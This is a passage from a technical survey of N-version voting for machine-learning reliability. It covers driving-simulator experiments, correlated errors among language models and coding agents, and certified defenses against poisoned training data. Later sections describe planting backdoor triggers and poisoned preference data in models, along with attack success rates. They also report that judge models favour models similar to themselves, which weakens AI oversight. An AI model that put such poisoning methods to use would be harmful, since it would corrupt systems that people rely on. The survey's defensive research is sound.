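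With three detectors, the voter accepted an object if two of them gave it the same label and their boxes overlapped by more than 80%. Overlap was the area the two boxes shared divided by the total area they covered. If no two detectors agreed, the voter returned nothing and the car kept its current speed and steering. The car drove the same route behind another vehicle ten times with each configuration. The table pools results from configurations with the same numbers of healthy and damaged detectors.

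| Detectors in use | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 of 30 |
| One damaged | 27 of 30 |
| Two healthy | 0 of 10 |
| One healthy, one damaged | 13 of 20 |
| Two damaged | 9 of 10 |
| Three healthy | 0 of 10 |
| Two healthy, one damaged | 0 of 20 |
| One healthy, two damaged | 12 of 20 |
| Three damaged | 8 of 10 |

The three-detector system tolerated one damaged detector, which is a clear improvement over relying on a single detector that might be damaged. But the experiment gives no evidence that driving with three healthy detectors is safer than driving with one, because neither setup crashed. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%.

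The safety of a pair of detectors depends on what the car does when they disagree and the system abstains. A pair with one damaged member crashed in 13 of 20 runs, while the healthy detector alone would have had no collisions. The two rarely agreed, so the car received no information about the vehicle ahead and carried on towards it. In these runs the first collision came about 65 frames into the drive, earlier than with a damaged detector alone. A pair can still be a good fail-safe design when the car responds to disagreement by slowing down.

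In 2025, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues added periodic restoration in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*. At fixed intervals, the system reloads one model from a safe copy, whether or not it has detected a fault. This is meant to stop damage from building up until most versions are faulty.

Cars using a three-version vote drove eight routes in four simulated towns, five times each with and without restoration. Models became damaged after eight seconds on average, and a drive lasted about 30 seconds. Without restoration, the car crashed in 33 of 40 runs. When the system restored a model every three seconds, the car never crashed. On one route, longer intervals of five, seven and nine seconds led to one, two and three collisions in five runs.

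This is strong evidence for restoration under very frequent faults, but not for voting, because no car in the driving test used a single model with restoration. The experiment also gave damaged models a two-thirds chance of being chosen for restoration. A real system would restore healthy models more often unless it could recognise damage.

The paper compares one, two and three versions in a mathematical model based on traffic-sign classifiers. With restoration every 300 seconds, their reliabilities are 0.920, 0.967 and 0.953. Two versions have the highest reliability because the model doesn't count an abstention as an error. However, the single version's accuracy when healthy is the average of the three classifiers, 93.7%, rather than the 96.0% reached by the best of them, AlexNet.

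The figure for three versions is probably too high as well. Let p be the chance that a version fails and α the share of its failures that it has in common with another version. If a third version joins a shared failure with the same probability α, the vote fails with probability

α(3 − 2α)p.

This is equivalent to an equation in Wen and colleagues' background section. Their final formula for three healthy versions multiplies one term by p a second time, and they report a reliability of 0.989. With their measured values, α = 0.444 and p = 0.063, the background equation gives 0.941, which is barely above the average classifier and below AlexNet alone.

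### One larger model at the same cost

Running three versions takes about three times as much computation as running one. A developer with that much computation available could instead use it all to run a single larger model, so the best of the existing versions may be too weak a baseline.

Suppose that tripling the computation cuts a model's error rate by 20%. A vote among three small models is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than 20% of one model's errors. By the formula above, three equally accurate versions can do this only if α is below about 0.35. At α = 0.5, the vote is only as accurate as one small model. The formula is rough because when two versions fail on the same input, the input is probably hard, so the third is more likely to fail too.

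Research on ensembles shows that either an ensemble or a single model can perform better. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk et al., 2020) reports that groups of image classifiers can be more accurate than one large network while using less computation. The advantage grew as the networks became larger. A likely reason is that enlarging a network helps less and less once it is large for its training data, while adding a second network can still correct some of the first one's random errors.

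Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Wisdom of Committees*, reached similar results for several kinds of task and network. They also tested cascades, which run a small model first and run others only if its confidence is low. One cascade matched the accuracy of a large image classifier and ran 5.4 times as fast. But this saving is an average, and a car needs enough computing power for the moments when every model runs, which are likely to be difficult ones.

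*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe et al., 2022) examined two benefits often claimed for ensembles beyond accuracy: better uncertainty estimates and better performance on unfamiliar data. It found that a single larger network could provide both, and that an ensemble's performance on unfamiliar data largely followed from its accuracy on familiar data.

These studies mostly average the models' scores and always return an answer. A voter that abstains should instead be compared with a single model that withholds its least confident outputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the four-model vote withheld 181 outputs and returned 81 wrong ones. The transformer alone would have done at least as well by withholding its own 181 least confident outputs, if these included at least 50 of its 131 errors. Afrin and Machida didn't test this, though it would have required no extra resources.

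A system that relies on one larger model has no other version to fall back on if that model is damaged, for example by a hardware fault that corrupts its weights. The first CARLA experiment shows the value of redundancy in that situation. Several versions are therefore most useful in a system that must survive the loss of one of them. A developer who wants a small gain in accuracy on clean data should try the larger model first.

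### How many tests a rare failure needs

A safety case may need to show that wrong outputs are very rare. A system that fails with probability p on each independent test passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a developer needs about 3/p tests without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4.7/p tests in total.

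| Claim: fails less often than | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |

The usual target for the most dangerous failures of airliner systems is less than one in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli base their argument about life-critical software on numbers like these.

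Testing the versions separately doesn't avoid the problem. With 3,000 failure-free tests each, a developer could show that three versions each fail less than once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, the majority vote would fail less than about three times in a million. But confirming that figure directly takes about a million tests of the whole system, and without them the claim depends on the assumption of independence, which Knight and Leveson rejected.

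The developer has to label a random sample of the inputs on which the versions agree, as well as the inputs on which they disagree. Labeling only the disagreements is enough to compare a vote with the best model, but it would miss errors that all the versions share. The random sample has to be large enough to rule out rare shared errors.

Comparing two reliable systems is easier than proving how reliable either one is. Suppose the best model fails once in 10,000 inputs, and the vote prevents half of these failures without adding any. The vote then corrects one error in every 20,000 inputs. If the two systems were equally good, five corrections and no new errors would happen by chance only once in 32 times. Finding five corrections takes about 100,000 inputs, but only the few on which the vote and the best model give different outputs need labels.

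The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 3,000 in 100 seconds, but they may all show the same lorry in the same light. Each drive in the CARLA experiments contained several hundred frames, but it is safer to count the whole drive as one test. The 40 drives without a collision are then compatible with a collision rate of up to 7% per drive, even under the simulator's conditions.

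Wrong labels also limit how accurately a test can measure failures. If one test label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail about 300 times in 300,000 tests. People can recheck those 300 cases, but they won't notice inputs where the vote makes the same mistake as the label, because the test counts those as correct.

Retraining a version means repeating much of this work. The new version may share more failures with the others even if it is more accurate than the old one, so the earlier tests no longer show how often the vote fails.

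## Results with language models

Hundreds of language models have answered the same public exam questions, so researchers have far more data on coincident failures among these models than Knight and Leveson had on their 27 programs. Two studies from 2026 also measured how often programs written by language models fail together.

### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On the HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13%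 by chance.

When two of three models give the same wrong answer, a voter with a quorum of two returns that answer instead of abstaining. At the average rate of such matches on HELM, this would happen in about 60% of the cases where two of the three models are wrong, instead of a third.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a matching rate about 13 points higher, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so the total number of matching errors can still fall. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly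 stated link between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models erred independently, each would need to be right only 70% of the time for a majority vote to reach 95%. But in this study, the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

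### Chance-adjusted agreement

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To measure similarity fairly, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

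If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and every question has k options, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, assuming they choose among the wrong options at random. κ is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models would, and positive when they agree more often.

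Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the models give the same answer on 80% of questions, κ is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues' full version uses the probabilities each model gives to the options. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. The full version also replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability the model gives to the right option. This avoids treating two models as opposites when one gives an option 49% and the other 51%. A voter that receives only final answers would still count them as disagreeing, so the simpler version suits voting better.

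Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A judge that decides which version is right could therefore favour the version that shares its errors.

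### Shared difficulty or shared faults

The formula for chance agreement assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose two models are always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the other half, where they answer independently. Each has an accuracy of 80%, and they give the same answer on about 70.7% of questions. κ is therefore about 0.15, although neither model influenced the other and all they have in common is which questions are hard for them. Dependence between isolated programs arises in the same way in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

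Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the correlation difficulty can explain. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how strongly ability affects the result, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. To allow for tempting wrong answers, Jo and colleagues applied the formula to each answer option separately. They then subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and checked whether the differences were correlated across models.

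Adjusting for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations in data from the same two leaderboards, and some fell from strongly positive to slightly negative. The working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports a similar result for 395 models. The median κ was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence remained between models from different families.

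But the adjustment can also hide dependence, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models learned the same false fact, the method will classify questions about it as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. Correlation among them appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. Similarly, 40 random forests trained to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 seemed uncorrelated until they included other kinds of model in the analysis.

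They also proved that any correlation between the models can be attributed to question difficulty if difficulty is defined flexibly enough. For each pattern of right and wrong answers across the models, one can define a type of question on which each model's success probability is 1 if it is right in that pattern and 0 if it is wrong. If each type occurs as often as its pattern, these definitions reproduce the data perfectly, and the models are independent within each type. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which differences between questions count as ordinary difficulty.

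For HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were nearly independent after allowing for difficulty or were too alike for the test to work. The other leaderboard gave clearer evidence of shared faults. Its models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who built them and how, rather than which subjects they were good at.

The dispute over whether models fail together because of hard questions or shared faults doesn't change how reliable a particular vote is. If two of three models fail on a question, the vote fails either way. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives rough estimates of how much error models share. On a given question, the random parts of separate answers were almost uncorrelated. But from question to question, two models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme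 cases. Averaging many answers therefore removes the random error but not the shared error.

The cause matters when a developer is choosing another version. A model trained on other data might help if all the existing models learned from the same flawed text, but no other model will help if the question lacks the necessary information.

### Models from different families

Choosing models from different families is the obvious way to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models that judged whether claims were true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two models accept a false claim, and ρ the correlation between these errors. The probability that both accept it is

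p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate at which both models would fail if their errors were independent, and the second is the increase from correlated errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both models accept about 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to about 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 17% reduces it slightly more, to about 8.0%.

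Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. With one kind of probe, pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but their shared errors were only slightly less common (8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8%). With another kind, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, but shared errors were more common (8.9% compared with 8.4%). The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a pair is much more informative than checking who made the models.

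More models may add little. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine frontier models used as judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. To see how this can happen, suppose every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ. The average of N equally accurate scores is then as precise as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this is about two. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

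Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as 61 < 72 and 61 > 72 written out in words. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. In an invented example with 100 pairs, both models accept the false claim in ten, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those six but misses the other four, in which at least one model accepts only the false claim.

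### When models read one another's work

Separately trained models can lose much of their remaining independence by communicating. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question with 90% accuracy. If they answer independently, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the second and third models instead see the first one's answer and each copies it at random half the time, each model is still 90% accurate, but the vote is wrong 8.2% of the time.

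| | Answers independently | Often copies the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 90% |
| Majority vote is wrong | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| All three agree | 73% | 84% |
| Unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% | 3.6% |

Copying makes the models agree more often and so look more reliable, but a unanimous answer is about 26 times as likely to be wrong. Testing each model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

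Scientific peer review provides a realistic test because reviewers first assess a paper separately and then discuss it. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ran up to eight AI reviewers from different model families on 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. They compared the results with recorded human judgements at each stage: the first reviews, the authors' replies, the discussion and the final decision.

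A single AI reviewer's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But eight AI reviewers together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and their combined reviews missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised. Human reviewers assessed the same papers, so hard papers alone don't easily explain why the AI reviewers' errors were more correlated.

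Discussion didn't correct these errors. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

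In another experiment, nine AI adjudicators each decided whether to accept papers submitted to a conference. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The conference had based its decisions on the human reviews, which probably explains part of this difference. Reviewers can also disagree legitimately about a paper's merits, so disagreeing with the human decision isn't necessarily an error.

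A shared input can make models less independent even if they don't communicate. *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) tested how well eight model deployments repaired corrupted inputs. All eight failed on 4.6% of items when each received its own randomly chosen corruption, and on 7.0% when they all received the same one. The average failure rate rose only from 59.2% to 59.9%. The study didn't meet the success criterion it had set in advance, so the result is only suggestive. A developer can still apply the idea by having each version retrieve its own documents instead of giving them all the same search results.

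Pooling reviewers works better if the aim is to find as many errors as possible. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Pooling counts an error as found if any system reports it, so a majority can't outvote a correct finding. However, it also keeps every false alarm, and Litvak didn't count those.

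### Programs written by coding agents

Ron and colleagues used AI coding agents in an experiment that followed the design of the 1986 one. They tested 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

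Using different agents or languages didn't prevent this. Among the 21 programs that ever failed, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, and so did 55% of pairs from different systems. The main cause was a mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

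Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is reasonable for the ambiguous angle described earlier, but the mistake about circles is geometrical, and a clear specification wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

The large drop described earlier, from an average of 387 failures for single programs to 131 for votes among three, depends heavily on the worst program, whose 10,469 failures make up 56% of all single-program failures. Without that program, the single-program average is 173.

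The published counts fit a simple pattern that explains the rest of the gain. In this pattern, 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of them fail on no others. Two more programs share ten failures, one fails only on inputs that every other program gets right, and 27 never fail. This accounts for all 429 coincident failures and reproduces the results of the votes.

| Source of failures | Average for one program | Average for a vote among three |
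|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | Almost 0 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures that occurred in only one program, but only a sixth of the failures on the shared inputs. On those inputs, 37.5% of single programs fail, and at least two programs fail in 31.3% of groups of three. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these are hard inputs with a θ of 0.375.

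If we leave out the worst program, voting reduces the average number of failures from 173 to about 123, or by 29% instead of 66%. The dependence also looks stronger, because the observed number of coincident failures stays at 429 while the number expected under independence falls to about 31. The expected number falls because the worst program fails often enough to account for most of the overlap expected by chance.

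Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. Most of these groups contain at least two programs that never fail on their own, so a faulty member cannot change the vote. There are 27 such faultless programs, which gives 2,925 groups with three of them and 7,371 with two, or 10,296 in total. The other 1,548 groups avoided failure because their faulty members failed on different inputs. These are 22% of the groups with at most one faultless program, so diversity did help, but in far fewer groups than the 11,844 that never failed.

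More testing would have provided much of the same protection. The worst program would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A 95% chance of detecting the fault behind the 419 shared failures would take about 7,200 tests, still few for a program that runs quickly. However, each test needs a known right answer, which Ron and colleagues got from a reference program. A developer without a reference program would have to get the answers some other way, whereas a voter can compare programs on any input.

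### Redundancy effectiveness

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers more varied tasks, with 224 programming-contest problems. Nogueira and colleagues collected programs in five languages from twelve models, using three styles of prompt. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests and ran them on about 30 more tests per problem.

To work out the redundancy effectiveness of voting, they count a program or a vote as correct on a problem only if it passes every test. For each group of programs, they calculate:

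- the gain, which is the vote's result (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus the average result of its members
- the available gain, which is the probability that the vote would be correct if failures were independent, minus the same average

Effectiveness is the total gain over many groups divided by the total available gain. The probability under independence is calculated by using each program's share of failed tests to find the chance that a majority passes one test, then raising that chance to the power of the number of tests.

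For example, suppose three programs each fail one of 30 tests. None is fully correct, so their average result is 0. If their failures were independent, a majority would pass a given test with probability of about 0.9967 and all 30 with probability of about 0.907, so the available gain is 0.907. If the programs fail different tests, the vote passes every test and the gain is 1. If they all fail the same test, the gain is 0. Across many such groups, split evenly between these two cases, the average gain is 0.5 and the effectiveness is 0.5 / 0.907, or about 55%.

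The average reliability of a single program was 0.88. Voting raised it to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. The effectiveness of voting was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so it achieved less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. These reliability figures are hard to reconcile with the study's other counts, in which only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. Averaging the results by problem may explain some of the difference.

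| How the five programs were chosen | Reliability | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. Same-model groups have the highest reliability in the table only because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so formed more of these groups.

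Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs fail the same tests, and found that the strongest models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. The weaker models often made the same simple errors, such as using a method that was too slow for large inputs, and the stronger models avoided these. Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models make more similar mistakes seems to contradict this result, but they measured whether two wrong answers match.

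Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same fault. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake. They judged how values on a grid were connected from general quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of from how the values were arranged. A developer who looked only at the test results would probably overestimate the diversity of the programs.

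### The case against safety-critical use

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. But Nogueira and colleagues argue that current language models lack the independence the method needs, and that developers should test the strongest single model before paying for several. Their most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97 when voting, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

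They also regard contest problems as a favourable case, because each is self-contained and has one correct behaviour. They excluded problems with several valid outputs, so legitimate disagreement never caused an abstention. Real software usually has vaguer requirements and more connections to other systems, which create more opportunities for the same misinterpretation to appear in several programs. However, they didn't test the largest frontier models, and newer models may make fewer of the simple errors that caused many shared failures.

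For safety-critical software, the main danger is a reliability claim that assumes programs fail independently. Two of Ron and colleagues' programs with the shared fault each fail on 419 inputs in a million. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about one input in 5.7 million. They actually fail together on 419 inputs in a million, about 2,400 times as often.

A stricter quorum would make better use of such programs if the system has a safe response to an abstention. Suppose that programs with the shared fault all give the same wrong output. A majority vote then returns that output in 31.3% of the possible groups, while a voter that requires all three programs to agree returns it in 4.7%. In another 72% of groups, the stricter voter abstains on those 419 inputs, and these abstentions also show developers where to look for the fault.

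## Voting against poisoned data, adversarial inputs and compromised models

A reliability test measures how often versions fail together on ordinary inputs. An attacker searches for or creates inputs that make them fail together, so a joint failure that would almost never happen by accident can happen whenever the attacker wants.

Suppose three independent versions answer a yes-or-no question about a picture, and each fails on 1% of slightly altered copies. The majority vote is wrong on about 0.03% of the copies, but an attacker who can try 10,000 copies has a 95% chance of finding one that fools it.

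Attackers can also act earlier, by planting examples in the training data or tampering with a model. Voting provides its clearest guarantee against planted examples.

### Poisoned training data

When all the versions learn from the same data, one planted example reaches every version. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prevent this by letting each example reach only one model:

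1. Calculate a number from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use that number to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

A training example's assignment to a part must depend only on the example itself. If it depended on the example's place in a list, inserting one example at the top could move all the others to different parts. Training on the same data must also produce the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

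Adding or removing an example then changes at most one model, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote, the leading label gets 30 votes and the runner-up gets 12. At worst, a poisoned example moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After eight such examples the vote is 22 to 20, and the result stands. A ninth makes it 21 to 21, and the rule for ties decides. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of poisoned examples that cannot change the result is

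(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. With t = 1, the example gives 17/2, or eight.

Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so the same vote withstands only four alterations. The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, and nobody has to identify them. However, it shows only that the poisoning did not change the answer, which may still be wrong.

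*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs on which the vote is right and provably stays right after a given number of changes to the training data. The table's last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is about 50%.

| Task | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
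| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With k models, the guarantee can cover at most k/2 changes, so adding models raises the limit but leaves each model fewer examples to learn from. This trade-off was worthwhile on digits, an easy task, but on photographs the extra models reduced both the accuracy and the guarantee. The best result on photographs was nine changes, or 0.018% of the 50,000 training pictures.

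Accuracy falls even more on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 categories. One network trained on all of them was 52.5% accurate, a vote among three partition models 35.9% and a vote among 16 models 18.3%. The partition models were also narrower, to save computation, but halving the single network's width lowered its accuracy by less than two points. The 16-model vote was thus 34 points less accurate than the single network, and even a unanimous vote withstands at most eight insertions into a training set of 1.28 million pictures.

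Partition voting can also help beyond its guarantee. Wang and Feizi planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They drew a black square on some training pictures, gave those pictures one chosen label, and measured how often test pictures with the square received that label.

| Size of the square | Planted pictures | Success against one network | Success against a 16-model vote |
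|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |

Each of the 16 models received a sixteenth of the planted pictures. About 80 pictures were too few for a model to learn a one-pixel trigger, but 24 were enough for it to learn a large trigger. The protection therefore depends on the attack, and an attacker can choose one that defeats it.

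### Getting more from the same data

Later methods try to strengthen the guarantee without leaving each model too little training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. The training sets overlap, but each example reaches only a limited number of models, so a guarantee can still be proved.

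*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the voting rule. The two labels with the most votes go into a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. In the vote of 30 to 12, eight models chose other labels. If six of them prefer the leader and two the runner-up, the leader wins the second round 36 to 14, and ten poisoned examples cannot reverse that result. The attacker may need fewer poisoned examples for a different attack, such as getting another label into the second round, so the guarantee is based on the attack that needs the fewest.

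With 50 parts of CIFAR-10 and ten changes to the data, the overlapping method had a certified accuracy of 50.3%, compared with 61.5% for a system with a run-off. With 20 changes, the accuracies were 19.9% and 47.6%. Both systems used 1,600 networks. Most of the improvement came from training 32 networks on each part and averaging their scores, since the run-off itself added at most 3.7 points on this task.

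There may be a limit to how much poisoned data any voting rule can withstand. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method trained on N examples can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. If a task needs 1,000 examples, for instance, a method trained on 50,000 could withstand on the order of 50 poisoned ones at most. Partition voting comes close to this limit because it can divide the data into N/n parts, each just large enough to learn from. They proved the conjecture only for several simplified tasks. If it holds generally, withstanding more poison requires models that learn from fewer examples. They doubled the certified robustness of partition voting on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without losing accuracy, by choosing better ways to vary the training images.

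Some datasets have too few labels to divide among many models. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a network of linked items in seven classes. Dividing its labels into 281 parts left about four labelled items in each, fewer than the number of classes. Even with only 80 parts, the vote's accuracy was close to 40%, compared with 78.8% for one model. To address this, they let each model label more items and train on those labels too. These extra labels don't weaken the guarantee, because each model derives them without using any other part's labels.

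A vote may not be necessary against attacks that only change labels. The standard guarantee assumes that one changed label is enough to switch a model's vote, but a model trained on thousands of examples usually withstands many more. Suppose three models agree, and an attacker has to change 1, 40 and 60 labels to switch them. The standard guarantee covers only one changed label, but switching two of the models takes at least 41, so the vote withstands 40.

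In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate these numbers for each model. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the vote on half of the correctly classified pictures withstood at least 219 changed labels with ten models, but only 173 with 1,000. In their comparisons, a single model trained on all the labels had higher certified accuracy than the votes. The calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they don't cover planted pictures. Still, they show that partitioning can lose robustness that the best single model would have had.

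### Partition voting for language models

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended partition voting to text. They divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small language model on each. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, to switch the system to a different tool. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 for one model.

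Long answers are harder to protect because changing one token changes the context for all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker also fine-tuned 20 copies of each of three models on human preferences between answers. With ordinary partition voting, the guarantee covered on average about the first six tokens of a response against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. The guarantee covers more if it only has to prevent a particular harmful continuation, since harmless changes of wording no longer count.

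In practice the vote resisted much more poison than this. With 10% of the preference data poisoned to make a model mention a chosen subject, voting reduced the attack's success rate in every comparison. Where the attack worked best against a single model, voting cut its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered to make a model fail, often by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Alterations made for one model often work on others too, which researchers call *transfer*.

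Adversarial inputs are likely to transfer between models trained for the same task because the models learn to use many of the same patterns, including faint ones that people ignore. When a picture's pixels change slightly, the gap between a model's scores for the right label and a wrong one changes roughly in proportion. The attacker alters the pixels in the direction that closes this gap fastest. If two models respond to similar patterns, their directions partly coincide, so an alteration that misleads one also pushes the other towards the same mistake.

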